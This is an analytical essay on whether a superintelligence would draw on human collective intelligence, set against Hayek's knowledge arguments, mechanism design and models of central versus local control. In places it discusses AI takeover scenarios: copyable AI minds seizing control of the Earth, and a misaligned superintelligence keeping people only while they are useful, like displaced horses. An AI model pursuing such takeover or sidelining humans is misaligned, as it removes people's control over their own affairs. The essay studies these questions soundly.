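# Would a superintelligence use human collective intelligence in its decisions?

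## What is the claim, and what steps does it rest on?

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all areas of thought. Nobody has built one. Human societies get many of their best results by spreading knowledge and decisions over large numbers of people, in markets, elections and scientific fields. Some authors think a superintelligence would work in a similar way, and some of them add that human groups would be among the minds it relied on. Much of the writing about superintelligence instead describes a single machine that gathers all the information it needs and makes every decision itself.

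Three researchers at Google, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), make this claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They call the idea of one giant mind "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They expect intelligence to grow as a city does, through interactions among eight billion people and, eventually, trillions of AI agents (programs that pursue tasks on their own), with people involved throughout. Their main support is historical: they argue that each earlier jump in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit rather than better individual brains, first through larger primate groups, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy. A large part of the dispute is whether this pattern applies to software, which can copy itself and share memories directly, unlike the creatures in that history.

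### What counts as a superintelligence

Some definitions of superintelligence settle the question before any evidence comes in. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It leaves open how that intellect would work, so a single computer or a network of them could qualify. It excludes companies and the scientific community, although they can do things that no individual can. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives much the same definition, which the expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* quotes.

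The economist Glen Weyl uses the word "superintelligence" more broadly than Bostrom does. The Harvard Gazette's *rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) reports his view that religious, governmental and corporate systems are already superintelligent, because they let large communities achieve goals that individual members could not. By that definition, the answer to the question is easily yes, because corporations draw on human judgement every day. The question is harder for the kind of superintelligence Bostrom describes, which outperforms people and is not made up of them.

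*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets the bar for superintelligence higher than a single person. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system at roughly the level of a median human, and ASI means superintelligence.) Under its definition, a superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it finishes in a tenth of the time or less. The report also considers a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people. That definition assumes that people add virtually nothing. Genewein and colleagues prefer their first definition, partly because the alternative may set the bar a good deal higher. The first definition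 leaves open whether people can still help, because a system can beat a team of experts at every task and still do somewhat better on some tasks with the team's help.

Bostrom's book also distinguishes three forms a superintelligence might take, and *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller interacting intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

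The notes compare speed with numbers using the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would probably be only a little faster than one. Groups also have to spend time communicating, and they need work that splits into parts. The notes therefore suggest that a fast mind could probably do anything a comparable collective could do, at least as well. The obvious exception is that groups bring together varied knowledge and approaches, but the notes discount it because one fast system could try varied approaches in turn. This reply works better for approaches than for knowledge, because a fast mind can think in ten ways one after another, but speed alone does not let it be in ten places at once.

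A collective superintelligence need not contain any people. All of its smaller intellects could be software. Human collective intelligence is narrower. It is the ability of groups of people to know or decide what no single member could, through markets, votes, discussion or science. For example, no contributor to a volunteer-written encyclopedia could have written more than a small part of it. Part of the advantage of groups is throughput. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a large accounting firm, where many people get through more work than one person could. Throughput is also the advantage that a machine could most easily get from more hardware, so it is a weak reason to think a superintelligence would want people.

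### Central authority and decentralised methods

In a centralised organisation, one unit collects the information and makes the decisions. A bus company works roughly like this when its head office sets the timetable and every driver follows it. In a decentralised organisation, many units make their own decisions using their own knowledge, and prices, votes, messages or rules coordinate them. For example, taxi drivers may choose for themselves where to wait. One driver knows that a concert ends at eleven, another knows that the last train is late, and the fares they earn lead them to where people need a ride.

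Central authority can coexist with local decision-making. The owner of a taxi firm may have full authority over every car and still let the drivers decide where to wait, because they do it better than she would. Weyl's example is Kaizen, the system of continuous improvement that Japanese factories introduced after the Second World War. Workers received selected information about the wider production process and their own part in it, which helped them improve their own step. Harvard Gazette quotes him as saying that nobody could teach every worker everything about building a car, so somebody had to bet on which information mattered most. That bet was made centrally, but the improvements came from the factory floor. The reading-group notes describe something similar in a chain store. When someone steals a packet of chewing gum, an employee on the spot reacts, guided by procedures and incentives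 that the company worked out months or years earlier.

Friedrich Hayek's argument that planners cannot gather the knowledge that markets use is the best-known case for decentralisation. One participant in an online discussion of it remarked that a planned economy can choose to use markets wherever it predicts that they will deliver the result at a good price. If so, the poor record of central planning implies at most that a superintelligence would sometimes use markets, or something like them, as a tool, not that it would give up central authority. Another participant argued that central management is limited by the size of the system relative to the mind that manages it, and that a machine that improves itself could keep raising that limit. Decentralisation might then be a remedy for a human weakness that the machine lacks.

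### The four steps

The argument that a superintelligence would use human collective intelligence has four steps:

1. A superintelligence picks whatever form of organisation best serves its goals.
2. For some decisions, that form is decentralised.
3. The best decentralised arrangement includes people.
4. Inclusion gives people a role worth having.

Each step can hold while the next one fails, and people who argue about the conclusion often have different steps in mind.

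The first step is the least controversial, since choosing good means to an end is a large part of what "intelligent" means. But it assumes that a single agent does the choosing and is free to choose how it is organised. Its builders might have fixed its structure in advance. Or there might be no single agent, which is closer to what Evans and colleagues describe. In their account, the superintelligence is the society of people and agents, so nobody chooses decentralisation. People would then have a place in it more because of history and institutions than because something had calculated that they were useful.

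Even if the machine can choose freely, it may not choose decentralisation. A system that can take in all the relevant information and process it in time has no obvious reason to divide up its decisions, and dividing them adds messages, delays and conflicts between local choices.

Even if dividing decisions among many minds helps, those minds need not be human. Genewein and colleagues sketch two possible societies of superintelligent systems. One is a vast collective of near-identical sub-agents that constantly share what they learn. The other is a shifting population of very different specialists and generalists that organise themselves through something like a competitive market. Neither sketch gives people a part in the work. Genewein and colleagues also list advantages of digital members. A program can copy itself together with its memories, start and stop copies on demand, and pass on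 experience much faster than speech or writing allows. They treat these societies as speculation and leave the place of humans in them as an open and more difficult question.

Some of the evidence from Evans and colleagues has the same gap. They report that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, produce internal debates between distinct perspectives, and that these debates partly explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. If that is right, it supports the idea that many viewpoints are better than one, but it doesn't support including people, because all the perspectives in each debate come from the same model.

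Finally, people may be useful to an intelligent system and still have no say in where it goes. Evans and colleagues mention a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, and they call the system "functionally more intelligent than he was". They tell this as a story about the growth of intelligence, but it also shows how little control a useful person can have. When they write that humans remain "in the loop", they appeal to the American founders' principle that power must check power. That principle is a reason to build institutions in which people have authority, but it gives little reason to expect a superintelligence to build them.

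Someone who thinks each of the four steps is 80% likely, assuming the earlier ones hold, should think the conclusion is only about 41% likely (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Whether the steps hold also depends on the decision and on the system's goals. An aligned system, which pursues what the people it serves want, might include them because they want to be included, even where they don't improve the decision. A misaligned system, which pursues something else, would include them only if it found them useful.

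### Data, advice and decisions

"Using" people can mean at least three things. Suppose a superintelligence manages road repairs in a city. It could locate potholes using the motion sensors in residents' phones, which makes residents a source of data, possibly without their knowledge. It could ask residents which streets matter most to them and then make the decision itself, which makes them advisers. Or it could give each neighbourhood a budget and let residents decide by vote which streets to repair. Residents hold a decision right, meaning the authority to make a given decision, only in this third case.

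Evidence for one of these uses does not support the others. For example, an experiment in which a machine makes better forecasts after reading human opinions supports collecting opinions, but not letting the people who hold them decide.

An adviser can in effect make the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. An adviser has real authority if the boss approves whatever she recommends, and a manager who signs papers he cannot assess has only formal authority. In their theory, real authority depends on who has which information. Subordinates gain more real authority when, among other things, the boss is overloaded or the decision is urgent. A superintelligence would probably suffer less from overload and haste than any human boss, so people advising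 it could not count on gaining authority in those ways. They would need to know something that it did not. The theory also suggests that residents could keep their vote on road repairs but have little real authority, if the machine wrote every option and they could not judge what it wrote.

Another question is whether a decision right can be taken back once given. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, begin by asserting that the boss of an organisation can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so only the top has formal authority. Subordinates can have only informal authority, which rests on an understanding that both sides keep because each would eventually lose more than it gained by breaking it. This is revocable delegation, the term used here for leaving a decision to others while keeping the power to take it back.

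Almost anything that a dominant superintelligence handed to people would be revocable in this sense. The understanding would last only as long as the machine would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Revocability also has a disadvantage for the machine. Aghion and Tirole find that giving subordinates more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the boss's control, and people who expect to be overruled have less reason to find things out or to try. This qualifies the point about planned economies and markets. A central authority can imitate most decentralised methods, but it will struggle to imitate those that work because nobody at the top can interfere.

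### "They Will Need Us"

A related argument, older and cruder, is that machines will always need something humans have, and will therefore keep us alive. In the early 2010s, the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala was writing a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, and he gave this claim its own category, "They Will Need Us". He had only two sources for it, one of them the novelist Samuel Butler, who argued in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. Sotala was sure he had heard the claim more often than that, so he asked the readers of an online forum for more examples. He wanted arguments that losing humanity would mean losing something essentially irreplaceable. He excluded the argument that machines would gain more from trading with people than from destroying them, because he already had citations for it.

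The answers varied. One respondent had interviewed the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought it very hard to remove every dependency from a complex system. Vinge also thought people would serve as a kind of backup, because they would rebuild the machines if the machines disappeared. Another respondent expected superintelligences to study their own origins closely, including humans, to work out what aliens they might meet. A critic replied that even if humans were an inexhaustible subject, keeping them would have to be a better use of resources than anything else the machine could think of. By that test, showing that people are useful is not enough to show that a superintelligence would keep them.

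Other respondents doubted that being needed would help humans. One joked about a future in which machines badly need humans, who turn out to have a special faculty for recognising mathematical truths, but give them work nobody would want. The machines keep them on "truth farms", where they judge one formula after another until the machines find a way to extract the faculty.

A separate reply on the forum came closest to the modern argument. Its author suggested that an advanced AI might be a peer-to-peer system, a network of equal nodes without a central controller. Every node would follow the same general rules of behaviour so that the nodes could think together. Such a system would resemble humankind more than a single person, because it would have fast nodes and slow links. Since the rules would be simple and general, they would treat humans as one more type of intelligent node, though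 a slow one. The rules would stop the machine nodes from withholding information, wasting effort on elaborate models of each other or going to war, and the same rules would protect people.

An early objection was that the AI in this scenario does not need humans, because it would lose nothing if they died out and preserves them only as a side effect of other processes. The proposer answered that humans are nodes of the system and that the system needs its nodes, but a network can lose one type of node and carry on with the rest. In terms of the four steps, the proposal includes people by design and offers no evidence that the arrangement works better with them in it. Their safety then depends on who can rewrite the rules. The premise about slow links is also doubtful for software. Genewein and colleagues expect digital systems to share experience at high bandwidth, and near-identical copies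 to share even the raw signals they learn from, so the slow links would mainly be those to people.

Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser released a draft of the survey for public comment. The final version, Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), appeared online in December 2014. Its discussion of reasons to do nothing about AI risk has no "They Will Need Us" heading, but it does include Francis Heylighen's "global brain", which is related to the peer-to-peer idea, and a reply that applies to both. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that minds that can copy themselves and communicate perfectly may be better understood as parts of one whole than as separate individuals, and that a community of them might be enough to take control of the rest of the Earth. If AI made up most of the global brain, it could do things that the other parts disagreed with.

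The published survey also covers the trade argument, which Sotala had set aside on the forum. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that the argument assumes the machines lack the will or the opportunity to eliminate people and replace them with a better trading partner. They borrow an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. The number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, and by 1924 the internal combustion engine had reduced it to less than two million. Clark observes that all the horses could have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed.

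## What knowledge could a superintelligence not simply collect?

Britain's horses lost their work because engines could do it more cheaply. People would be in a stronger position if they had something a superintelligence needed and could not get without them. The usual candidate is knowledge. Economists have argued for a century about whether a central authority can gather the knowledge an economy depends on, and several writers now apply the same arguments to AI.

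### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate in 1920. *Economic Calculation in Light of Advances in Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (Lambert and Fegley, 2023) explains his argument that machines, land and materials have no money prices unless people can own and trade them. Without prices, a planner has no common unit for comparing costs. For example, a railway through a hill might need more steel and less land than one around it, and the planner could not tell which was cheaper. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up.

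Friedrich Hayek turned the debate towards knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that somebody makes plans in any economy, and that the dispute is about who. A central planner has to obtain what everybody else knows, while separate planners need only enough extra information to fit their plans together. Much of what they know is local, meaning that it concerns particular circumstances of time and place. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who earns his living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Hayek thought that society could use such knowledge only by leaving the decision to the person who had it, or by making the decision with his active cooperation. The second option matters here because a person can cooperate without having the right to decide.

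His best-known example concerns tin. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Users of tin cut back, and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become scarcer too, which affects their own substitutes and everything made from any of these materials. A cannery might move its soup into glass jars, while a maker of solder with no good alternative pays the higher price. To get the same result by giving orders, a planner would have to know which of the two could manage without tin.

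The price conveys only how scarce tin has become compared with other goods. Tin users do not need to know whether demand rose or supply fell, where it happened, or who now needs the tin more. Hayek's "marvel" is that tens of thousands of people use less tin although perhaps only a handful know the cause and nobody has given an order.

Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same solution as a market. But he thought such a mind would still need something like prices. It would give each scarce resource a number for its importance and adjust the numbers one by one, since it could not rework the whole plan after every small change. A superintelligence might therefore use prices among its own parts without any people trading. The tin example shows how minds that each know little can coordinate, but it is a reason for a machine to include people only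 if the machine cannot get what they know.

At least five different obstacles might prevent it from doing so:

1. There is too much to compute.
2. Facts change before they reach the centre.
3. Some knowledge is tacit, so people cannot put it into words.
4. Some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts.
5. Some people gain by misreporting what they know.

### Computing the plan

In the 1960s Lange described the market as a pre-electronic computing device, and he expected a computer to solve its equations in less than a second. *AI won't fix central planning*, a 2026 essay from Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people who build AI, describes two efforts to realise this hope. Victor Glushkov proposed a national planning network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, but it would have cost more than a trillion of today's dollars and they refused to pay. Chile's socialist government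 tried a version over telex machines in 1971, and the coup of 1973 ended it. Computing was a real constraint at the time. The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2023) describes a one-year planning problem for one large industry that took several years to solve.

Economists of the Austrian School, who follow Mises and Hayek, reply that faster computers do not address their argument. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, describe the Austrian position as a claim about what a planner can know, not how much it can compute. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* distinguishes computation from economic calculation, which means using market prices to work out what a resource would be worth in its other uses. A computer can process those prices, but it takes trade to produce them. Phelan and Wenzel (2023), in *Big Data, Quantum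 Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate*, conclude that even with no limit on the volume, speed or variety of data, central organisation would be unlikely to displace markets, because markets do more than bring scattered information together.

Greater intelligence nearly removes the computing obstacle. Some planning problems grow so fast with the number of goods that no computer could solve them exactly. But Hayek himself said that markets only approximate what is possible in theory, so a superintelligent planner would only need a better approximation. The task would be harder if the economy were full of other advanced AI systems, since they would probably behave in more complicated ways than today's people and firms.

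### Getting the facts to the centre

Hayek also doubted that local facts could reach a central planner in a usable form. The planners of his day worked from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality. A table might show a thousand tonnes of coal in a region without showing that half of it lies beside a broken crane. The crane might also be repaired before the planner learned that it was broken.

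Sensors, cameras and tracking tags have already reduced this obstacle by reporting on individual items, so a planner no longer has to rely on totals. Cosmos Institute cites the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, who argue that AI could erode the traditional advantages of decentralisation partly in this way. A system that reasons better can also infer more from fewer reports. For example, it might work out that the crane had broken from the ships waiting outside the port.

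But a superintelligence would still need equipment to collect data from every farm field. One reader who replied to the Cosmos Institute essay thought that AI could probably learn which data to collect, but that the data would be extremely expensive. Asking a farmer which corner of a field drains badly costs very little. People would have a role as sources of information as long as they were cheaper than the equipment, and that role would shrink as the equipment became cheaper.

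Even a superintelligence could not get information from a distant place instantly. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel the 20,000 kilometres to the far side of the Earth. A person or machine there that has to act sooner cannot wait for instructions, so a superintelligence would leave some decisions to be made locally. But people need around 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, so where delay is the only problem, a local machine is the better choice.

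A system can leave many decisions to local units and still be highly centralised. Another reader of the essay compared a human body with an ant colony. Individual cells do most of the work in a body, but its information is far more centralised than a colony's. The reader accepted that a completely planned economy was unlikely, but still expected AI to make society much more like a body.

### Tacit knowledge

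The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". Someone who can ride a bicycle usually cannot explain how she keeps her balance. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) similarly argues that much of what people know at work is an ability to notice certain conditions, and that they could not list this knowledge for a government agency.

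Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who meets a local business owner to discuss extending his loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from past meetings, which she experiences as a single impression. According to the essay, a machine could not fully replace her, because she interprets the meeting through years of experience in the community, her reputation suffers if she gets it wrong, and her questions affect what the owner says. A model trained on recordings of such meetings would learn only from what somebody had chosen to record. Cosmos Institute concludes that AI can never be fully independent of human judgement, even in principle.

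Driving is a difficult case for this argument. Polanyi thought that learning the theory of the motor car could not replace a driver's skill, yet cars now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute accepts this but replies that driving mostly involves seeing and moving in a constrained physical setting, whereas the bank manager has to make sense of people's intentions. One reader answered that predictions of the form "AI excels at X, but falters at Y" have often been wrong over the past decade, and asked how long AI would take to pass a good test of social reasoning. The same reader expected machines to need at least ten more years to master the most skilled manual work, mainly because robots lack suitable bodies.

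The critics are right about skill. Polanyi argued that people cannot tell others everything they know, but a machine that learns by watching or practising does not need them to. The argument about recordings depends on people continuing to decide what the machine records, but a superintelligence could choose its own sensors and ask its own questions. The bank manager's senses and training also filter what reaches her, but that does not mean she can never escape her teachers' judgement.

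Personal acquaintance with someone is harder to replace than skill. The manager has dealt with this owner for years, and he may speak more openly to her than to a machine. A superintelligence could be a much better judge of character and still lack that history unless it had watched their meetings or she agreed to share what she remembered.

*The Future Worth Building Is Human* (July 2026), by the AI company Thinking Machines, applies Hayek and Polanyi to AI. It argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting, not because planners lack intelligence, and that gathering this knowledge for a centralised intelligence "faces the same challenge". It makes an exception for fields such as chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and there is no hidden knowledge. It concludes that AI must be distributed, with each organisation shaping models around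 what its own people know. Thinking Machines builds tools for customising models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

The statement gives little evidence about machines far more capable than today's. Its industrial example is Toyota, which brought expert craftsmen back onto its production line in 2014 to develop their knowledge and craft. Thinking Machines also complains that developers train most AI in a few places and then freeze it. That fairly describes many current products, but a superintelligence could keep learning wherever it worked. It could place copies of itself in ten thousand workshops and pool what they learned, much as Genewein and colleagues expect digital systems to share experience. Learning would be as distributed as Thinking Machines wants, but it would not involve people.

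### Knowledge that does not exist yet

In his 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. He pointed out that it would be absurd to hold a contest if everyone knew the winner beforehand. Likewise, nobody knows which goods are worth making, or how cheaply firms can make them, until firms try. Better communications cannot help a planner collect these facts before then, because nobody has them yet.

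Cosmos Institute illustrates this with the Walkman, the portable cassette player Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys consistently suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that could not record, and the rest of the company objected. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, went ahead because he had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

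That may be true of what consumers said, but Morita formed his idea by watching what they did, and a machine can do that too. The Walkman is also an example chosen because it succeeded. Plenty of entrepreneurs have lost money on similar hunches, so the case is weak evidence that people have a special talent for such guesses. It is better evidence that ideas need to be tried out, because Morita could not know he was right until people bought the Walkman.

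The economist Israel Kirzner distinguished having information from being alert enough to act on it. Cosmos Institute retells his story of a mother with a teething child who buys a colourful toy for five dollars, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the information but had not thought of using it. Cosmos Institute infers that a planner with complete data could still miss opportunities, because alertness is not a matter of drawing conclusions from known data. But the story describes a human weakness that greater intelligence would reduce, since a superintelligence could consider far more combinations of objects than a parent could.

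Greater intelligence would therefore reduce the need for trial and error without removing it. A system that guessed better could skip many trials, and one reader of the Cosmos Institute essay suggested that AI might do this inside large firms by helping them evaluate their own ideas. People would not necessarily have to run the trials that remained. A machine can make a sample of a new alloy and bend it to see whether it cracks, or send a van to test whether a new delivery route is quicker. The Walkman did need people as customers. A superintelligence could have designed the player, set the price and studied the sales, but it would still have needed data from customers deciding whether to buy, unless it could simulate them well enough.

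Letting many people run their own trials may still have advantages. Hayek warned that discovery stops when a majority can prevent a few people from experimenting, and a single planner with one set of assumptions could have the same effect. Cosmos Institute notes that an entrepreneur who bets wrongly loses his own capital, while a society that dismantles its price system makes a bet it cannot reverse. These are good reasons to run many independent trials with limited stakes, but a superintelligence could run them through its own copies, provided the copies differed enough to try different things.

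Hayek conceded that nobody can measure how well competition uncovers facts that nobody knows, and that we can only compare societies that use it with societies that don't. He thought history clearly favoured the societies that use it, but the planners in that comparison were human. He also conceded that an economy would produce more than a market does if one computer could be given all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire, but he dismissed this as a standard no known method could meet. A superintelligence might come closer to it than any method he knew.

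### Knowledge that people withhold

Even people who can put their knowledge into words may prefer not to share it. The economist Leonid Hurwicz made this problem central to the theory of institutions in 1972. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's 2007 Nobel lecture, illustrates it with the sale of a single object. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller, and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values. If the buyer's is higher, the mediator recommends a sale at a price halfway between them.

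Consider a seller whose true value is $0. If he admits it, he sells for $10 to a buyer who reports $20 and for $50 to a buyer who reports $100. If he claims that his value is $80, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer. Assuming that the buyer is honest, his expected profits are:

- honest: ½ × $10 + ½ × $50 = $30
- lying: ½ × $0 + ½ × $90 = $45

So he lies, and a buyer whose true value is $100 has the same reason to claim $20.

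A plan is incentive compatible if honesty and obedience are each person's best policy when everyone else is honest and obedient. Myerson calculates how often trade can take place under such a plan if it treats buyer and seller alike. When only one of them reports being eager to trade, the mediator has to cancel one sale in six at random. The remaining sales take place at the less eager trader's own value, which is $20 for the buyer or $80 for the seller. A seller with a true value of $0 now expects to gain $33.33 whether he lies or not, so he has no reason to lie. These mixed cases make up half of all cases, so the mediator cancels a worthwhile sale with probability ½ × ⅙ = 1/12.

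The mediator makes no mistakes in this example, and a more intelligent one would lose just as many sales. The loss comes from relying on reports by people who can gain by lying. Greater intelligence helps only where the machine can get the information another way, for example by inferring the seller's value from his past purchases. People might respond by hiding more of what they do.

Hurwicz's problem does not by itself favour markets over central control. In the late 1970s, several economists, including Myerson, independently found that a trusted mediator who hears everyone's private information can reproduce the outcome of any institution in which people act rationally. This result is called the revelation principle. The mediator calculates what each person would have said and done in the original institution, including any lies, and recommends the actions that would have resulted. Nobody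 gains by lying to the mediator, because it has already allowed for any lie that would have helped them. In principle, a superintelligence could copy the results of any market or election in this way. But people would have to trust the machine, and they would have to put their knowledge into a report, which they can't do with much of their tacit knowledge.

Trust would be hard to secure. If the seller in Myerson's improved plan learned that the buyer had reported $100, he could expect $66.67 by claiming $80 but only $50 by telling the truth. The plan therefore works only if the mediator keeps the reports confidential. People also need to believe that nobody will use their reports against them. Myerson similarly argues that governments need to give investors credible guarantees that they will not seize what the investors build. A superintelligence that depended on honest reports might have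 to bind itself in a similar way, which is hard for a system that can revoke whatever it grants. It would also have to let people profit from what they knew, as the seller does, though it would still make the rules.

### People's own wants and plans

Most of these obstacles would also arise in a world without people. A large economy of machines would be hard to compute and slow to report on, and machines with conflicting goals could mislead one another. Knowledge of what people want is different because it is about human minds. Hayek defined the economic problem as making the best use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Thinking Machines similarly describes values as residing in individual people's heads and resisting consolidation.

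How much a superintelligence would need this knowledge depends on its goals. In his lecture, Hayek distinguished an economy in the strict sense, where somebody directs resources according to one ranking of goals, from a market order, where people pursue many different goals that nobody knows in full. A misaligned superintelligence would run something like an economy in the strict sense, directing resources according to its own ranking. It would want to know what people want only to predict, persuade or trade with them. An aligned superintelligence would need to know what people want in order to do its job.

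A superintelligence could learn a lot by asking people and observing them. Cosmos Institute discusses a proposal by Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute for AI intermediaries that would negotiate on behalf of large groups of consumers and pay suppliers for the benefit delivered instead of for hours or subscriptions. Cosmos Institute objects that the intermediary would have to decide what counted as a benefit, and would be approximating something that consumers themselves can only approximate. Greater intelligence would improve the approximation, but the consumer would still be the obvious person to ask whether it was right.

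Asking works less well when people have not yet decided what they want. Cosmos Institute argues that taking part in exchange changes what people want, so a planner has no fixed set of preferences to measure. Someone thinking of moving to another city, for example, may not know what she wants until she has visited two or three and talked to her family. A superintelligence might predict her choice correctly, but telling her the prediction might change her choice, and if it acted on the prediction without asking her, she would not have made the choice herself.

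An aligned superintelligence that wanted people to live by their own decisions would have to leave such choices to them, even if it could predict every one, because the choices are theirs to make, whether or not they would choose better. This reason gives people little claim to decide how to schedule freight trains, since they may care a great deal about the result but have no view on the method.

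## When would it pay a superintelligence to leave decisions to others?

Even if a superintelligence could collect most of what people know, it might get better results by leaving some decisions to others. Whoever is on the spot may react sooner, or work harder, when they are in charge. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) presents a mathematical model of when centralised control works better than local control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI that can do all human cognitive work to centralise decisions across much of the economy, but their model also identifies conditions under which local control is better.

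### A headquarters and two cafés

The model has a headquarters and two local managers. In one of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples, a café chain, the assets are the cafés. A café's owner has the final say over it in any situation the contracts don't cover. Headquarters owns both cafés under central ownership, while each manager owns her own under local ownership.

The parties first agree on who owns what. Each then invests effort that no contract can specify. A manager might learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat, for example, but nobody can write down in advance what she should find out. Finally, the cafés earn money and the parties divide it.

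The division follows a rule called the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over every order in which the three parties could join one at a time. The managers cannot work together without headquarters, so a manager who joins before headquarters adds only what she can earn alone. She joins before headquarters in half of the orders, when only headquarters is there in a sixth, and last in a third.

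Two numbers then determine how much a manager gains from extra effort:

- λ, the coordination gain, is how many times more her effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only hers. It is at least 1.
- α, local autonomy, is the share of her effort's value that she could still realise without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Let v be the value of some extra effort when she works with headquarters and only her own café is available. If headquarters owns the cafés, she can earn nothing alone, but her effort is worth λv when she works with headquarters. If she owns her café, the effort is worth αv alone and v with headquarters. The case in which she joins last is the same either way, so the difference lies in the rest of her reward:

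- central ownership: λv/6
- local ownership: v/6 + αv/2

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters' own incentive to invest is never weaker under central ownership. Each party invests too little to begin with, because it bears the full cost of its effort but receives only part of the return. Stronger incentives therefore increase the total. So if λ > 1 + 3α, central ownership produces more for the parties to share, which is the first proposition.

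Suppose v is $60 and α is 0.5, so the threshold is 2.5. Local ownership gives the manager $10 + $15 = $25 for her extra effort. Central ownership gives her $20 if λ is 2 and $30 if λ is 3.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When λ is 2, the manager works harder as an owner but headquarters works less hard, so central ownership may still be better if headquarters' work matters enough. If a superintelligence ran headquarters, its work would probably matter far more than any manager's, so a λ below the threshold would be weak evidence for local control.

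Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also argue that coordination is simpler through a centre. Ten cafés dealing directly with one another would need 90 links, counting each direction separately, but only ten links to a headquarters. Prices can replace many of those links, as in Hayek's tin example, but markets have transaction costs too. Cosma Shalizi's short note *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?* points out that the standard proof that markets reach an equilibrium requires a market for every contingency, so participants would have to follow an enormous number of prices. He suggests there may be a trade-off between the difficulty of a central planner's problem and the transaction costs of the decentralised alternative, though he calls the idea "seriously underbaked".

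### When local knowledge cannot move

The second proposition adds the assumption that each café is worthless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, which she cannot transfer. If headquarters owns both cafés but works with only one manager, the other café adds nothing, so the coordination gain disappears from that part of the bargaining. Headquarters has the same incentive to invest under either arrangement. A manager who owns her café still has the extra αv/2, because she could run it alone if negotiations failed. Local ownership is therefore better however large λ is, as long as α is above zero.

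AI changes this result if it makes the knowledge transferable. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, it does this by making written records easier to use, extracting skills from recordings of people at work, and finding patterns that no person could have listed. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but they argue that detailed sales data can now give the executive the advantage. Once the knowledge is transferable, headquarters can own both it and the café, so the first proposition applies again.

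Transferable knowledge does not by itself make central ownership better. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's (2025) workshop slides include a simpler version of the model, with one entrepreneur, one headquarters and no gain from coordination. In that version, when the entrepreneur's knowledge can be transferred, the better owner is the party whose effort responds more usefully to ownership.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb objects that knowledge can also move outwards. He notes that a franchise's headquarters often holds the tacit knowledge about, for instance, marketing and supply chains, while a manual already spells out many of the local decisions. A restaurant owner with powerful AI could forecast demand and manage stock without a headquarters. Goldfarb also points to Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which supply logistics and payments while thousands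 of independent sellers make the business decisions.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the logic can favour decentralised decisions, but they think large coordination gains would still favour centralisation. Goldfarb assumes that AI spreads widely and remains under human control. But if a superintelligence ran headquarters, it would choose how much knowledge to share, and a restaurant owner could not count on getting enough to become independent.

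### How much headquarters can handle

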